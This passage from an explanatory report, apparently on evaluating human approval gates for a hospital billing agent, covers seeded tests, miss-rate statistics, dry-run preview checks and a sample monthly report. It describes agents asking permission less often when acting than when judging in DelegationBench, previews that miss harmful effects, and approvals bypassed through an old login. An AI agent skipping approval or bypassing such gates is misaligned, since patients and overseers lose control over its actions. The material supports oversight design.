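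**Keeping tests from executing.** As in Anthropic's experiment, approving a seeded request should run nothing, so the request should have no tool call behind it. The software would compute the request's fingerprint with a separate test key that the billing system rejects, so even a programming error couldn't turn an approval into an action. A clerk alarmed by a seeded request might also phone the insurer or correct an account by hand, so the screen should reveal that it was a test as soon as the clerk answers.

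**What to tell reviewers.** The hospital owes its employees more explanation than Anthropic's testers got. It should tell clerks that tests occur, roughly how often, who sees the results and what happens after a miss, and withhold only the timing. It should also tell them to treat every request as real, because the worst outcome would be a clerk approving a real leak because they assumed it was a test.

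Seeding also changes the attention it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters that were present in only 10% of displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays with known targets, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays. Detection improved mostly for targets that resembled the extra ones. In one experiment, detection of the letter that appeared in 80% of the extra displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the letter in the other 20% rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.

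So a clerk who has seen ten seeded files with patient lines will probably get better at spotting patient lines, but hardly better at spotting a correction from the wrong batch. The hospital should rotate the kinds of fault and report each kind separately. It also shouldn't count on seeding to stop clerks from missing faults, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

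### How many tests

If the clerks miss none of n tests, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate is the value p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With a true miss rate above p, a clean run of n tests would happen less than 5% of the time. The answer is close to 3/n, so 60 tests without a miss put the limit at about 5%. Misses raise it quickly:

| Dangerous tests | Misses | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
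|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

At one dangerous test per working day, the office collects 60 in three months, which is enough to judge the office as a whole but not an individual clerk. If three clerks split the tests evenly, each sees 20, and a clerk who catches all 20 could still miss one in seven in the long run. The calculation assumes that every test is equally hard and that one result doesn't affect the next, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

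### Why a half-dangerous study flatters reviewers

Testing the clerks in one afternoon with 60 dangerous requests and 60 good ones would be quicker, but it would almost certainly overstate how well they catch dangerous requests in normal work, because people look harder for things they expect to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

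*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent". Their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change, and professionals were no more resistant to the effect than novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be inflated. The comparisons also all involved visual search, which is only loosely similar to reading an approval request.

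Signal detection theory separates the ability from the inclination. If H is the share of dangerous requests a reviewer refuses and F the share of good ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, and d′ measures the ability. With the combined-consequence interface, the volunteers of Hossain and colleagues refused 75.8% of dangerous requests and 14.2% of good ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.77. Half of their requests were dangerous. In an office where nearly everything is fine, a clerk might refuse only 1% of good requests. With the same d′, that clerk would catch 29% of the dangerous ones. The 1% is an assumption, but it shows how far the catch rate can fall without anyone becoming less able.

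Seeded tests have a milder version of this problem. If 20 dangerous tests and 20 twins are mixed in with 800 real requests a month, about 2.4% of the requests the clerks see are dangerous, compared with perhaps 0.1% in reality. Using fewer tests would be more realistic, but it would take longer to get a result.

Caruso and colleagues found that people leaned more towards answering "absent" in studies that told them after every answer whether they were right, presumably because the feedback taught them how rare the targets were. The hospital should therefore give clerks feedback on seeded requests, but not keep confirming that their ordinary approvals were correct.

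### Testing the dry run

A preview is a prediction, so the hospital can check it against what happened. The software compares the effects in each preview with those recorded in the billing system's change log and the mail server's log. It can check all of the month's approved actions, so the hospital doesn't need to sample them.

Live comparison mixes two causes of error, because the preview may have been wrong from the start or the data may have changed afterwards. A replay separates them:

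1. Pick approved actions from the log, including some of every kind.
2. Restore a protected copy of the billing system to its state just before each preview. Its outgoing mail goes to a local folder.
3. Do the dry run again on the copy and save the preview.
4. Restore the same state and execute the saved call in full.
5. Compare the two sets of effects row by row.

A simulator tested against recorded interactions needs to start from the state that existed before each one. *MCP-Persona* rebuilt that state when it tested its simulation of 14 tools from a workplace app against 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. Without that state, the simulator might have failed only because it lacked a particular user's record.

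For one correction, the comparison might look like this:

| Effect | Preview | Execution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of charge 88213 | Active → reversed | Active → reversed | Match |
| Patient's balance | $60 → $30 | $60 → $30 | Match |
| Ledger entry number | 5,001 | 5,002 | Ignored under a written rule |
| Email to the person who pays the bill | None | One sent | Missed effect |

The email is the serious one because an automatic notice to a parent or spouse who pays the bill can reveal a blood test that the patient had kept private.

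The office should write down beforehand which differences don't count, such as entry numbers and times, because a comparison that is too strict produces many false alarms. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared agents' tool calls with the intended ones. A rule that required every argument to match accepted 600 of 1,011 calls, but two people who judged a sample estimated that 94% and 96% of the calls did what was intended. Most of the mismatches were differences in format.

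Comparing too little is worse, because it can miss a changed effect. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) froze an agent's history just before a decision, had the model make that decision again and compared the immediate effects. In 22 of 23 pairs that disagreed, the model had still called the intended tool, so a check of tool names would have missed the change. Checking that the task was finished is not enough either, since in 13 of 420 runs the task check passed although the effect the user had authorised was lost. The hospital needs this kind of replay only if it lets the agent start again after the preview instead of executing the saved call.

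A single similarity score can also hide the error that matters. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) scores a model's invented results partly by F1, which combines the share of predicted items that are right with the share of real items that the prediction includes. A preview that lists eight effects correctly and omits one email gets an F1 of 0.94. The hospital should report missing and false effects separately, because a missing effect can cause harm, while a false one mostly wastes the reviewer's time. Mature tools make both kinds of error. According to Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* documentation, the tool's preview of changes to cloud services doesn't evaluate certain linked templates, so it can omit their resources. The preview also lists a change for every setting that uses a particular function, even if the value will stay the same.

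Ordinary actions rarely have hidden harmful effects, so measuring the missed-harm rate requires planting some. Wu and colleagues hid file deletions at four depths: in a script, a build file, a chain of scripts and a compiled program. The hospital's database staff could plant similar effects in the copy, such as a trigger that sends an email or one that changes a second account, along with a harmless version of each. If the preview shows all of 60 planted effects, the earlier formula gives an upper limit of about 5% on the missed-harm rate for effects of those kinds.

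### Comparing two gate designs

The office can test whether a request that states the combined consequence works better than its present one by randomising when clerks use each design. For each pair of weeks, a coin toss decides which week uses the new design, so every clerk works with both, as every participant did in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Both designs get the same mix of seeded requests, and no clerk sees the same seeded request twice. Measuring the present design for three months and then the new one for three more would be easier, but by then the clerks would have had more practice and the agent might have been updated, so either could explain a difference in the results.

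To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each design needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

dangerous requests, where p₁ and p₂ are the two unsafe approval rates. With 20 dangerous tests a month, each design gets 10:

| Present design | New design | Dangerous requests per design | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.0% | 24.2% | 36 | 4 months |
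| 15.0% | 5.0% | 138 | 14 months |
| 32.5% | 24.2% | 460 | Almost 4 years |

The first and last rows use rates from the interface study, which had 120 dangerous requests per design. Those were more than enough to compare the best interface with the barest prompt, but far too few to compare the best interface with the chronological log.

More dangerous requests are needed when each person uses only one design. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of dangerous requests per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With six requests per person and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the 460 requests per design become 690, which requires 115 people per design, compared with the 20 in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

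A single hospital can therefore detect only large improvements. For smaller ones, several hospitals would have to pool their results.

The new design also mustn't block many more legitimate requests. To show that it lowers their approval rate by less than five percentage points, the office would need about 445 legitimate requests per design, assuming both designs approve 90% of them. The office can collect these from real requests within two months, though a second person has to check them. Before it starts, the office should write down its main measure and the smallest difference worth acting on. The analysis should allow for differences between clerks and between test requests, for example with a mixed-effects model.

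### What published benchmarks leave out

Recent benchmarks test the agent or the software and replace the human reviewer with something simpler. Pochampally's *DelegationBench* has 156 short scenarios in which an agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All ten models asked less often when they had to carry out the task than when they only judged a proposed action. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. That is a good reason to put the gate in software, and it makes a vendor's score from a judging test weak evidence of how often its agent will ask. But when an agent did ask, a program standing in for the reviewer always answered yes, so the benchmark can't measure whether a person would have caught a mistake.

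*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and scores whether requests for approval are justified and whether protected actions ran without approval. Of its 397 tasks, 35 centre on authorisation. On those, working with a human partner played by GPT-4.1 raised the share of safe outcomes by an average of 26.9 percentage points across five older models. The result therefore doesn't account for fatigue in human reviewers.

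Benchmarks of previews have the same gap. Caper's tests measure whether a model decides correctly after seeing a command's effects, and *MCP-Persona* measures whether simulated replies resemble real ones. Neither includes a person reading the result, and none of the four benchmarks measures a reviewer's attention over weeks of mostly harmless requests. The hospital can use them to choose a product, but it has to run its own seeded tests.

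### A monthly report

The figures below are invented. They cover 400 runs over 20 working days in November, and the counts of real work exclude seeded requests.

| Measure | Result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gate rate | 3,600 of 24,000 calls (15%), 400 of 400 runs | As designed |
| Approval rate | 776 of 800 requests (97%) | No conclusion possible |
| Unsafe approval rate, September to November | 9 of 60 (15%), upper limit 25% | Too high |
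| – Patient lines in a message | 1 of 20 | |
| – Genuine second blood test | 2 of 20 | |
| – Charge from the wrong batch | 6 of 20 | The main weakness |
| Legitimate approval rate, same months | 57 of 60 twins (95%) | Acceptable |
| Decision time | Mean 55 seconds, median 48. 62 of 400 correction requests took under 10 seconds | Too fast to compare eight pairs |
| Waiting time | Mean 70 minutes, median 55, longest 6 hours | Acceptable for billing |
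| Bypass rate | 4 of 3,464 corrections and messages (0.1%) | All four used an old login |
| Workload | 46 out of 100, up from 41 | Only three clerks answered |
| Brier score on the 60 dangerous tests | 0.13 | Clerks were about 90% sure, right or wrong |
| Preview match rate | 3,391 of 3,460 approved actions (98%) | 66 of the 69 mismatches were payments that arrived after the preview |
| Missed harm | 3 of 3 harmful effects in live work, 1 of 30 planted | One email trigger caused all four |

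The manager should deal with the email trigger first. Three people received notices about someone else's care, which the 98% preview match rate did not reflect. The agent should stop making corrections until the trigger is turned off or the preview lists the emails it sends. The old login also has to be removed the same day, however small the bypass rate looks.

The billing system should enforce the batch limit, so the clerks no longer have to catch wrong-batch errors. Confidence ratings wouldn't help find the remaining mistakes, because a clerk who answered "85%" every time would also score about 0.13.

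If 10 of a year's 10,000 requests are dangerous, the clerks would approve one or two of them at an unsafe approval rate of 15%, and two or three at the upper limit of 25%. Both estimates are probably low, because the tests themselves keep the clerks more alert.
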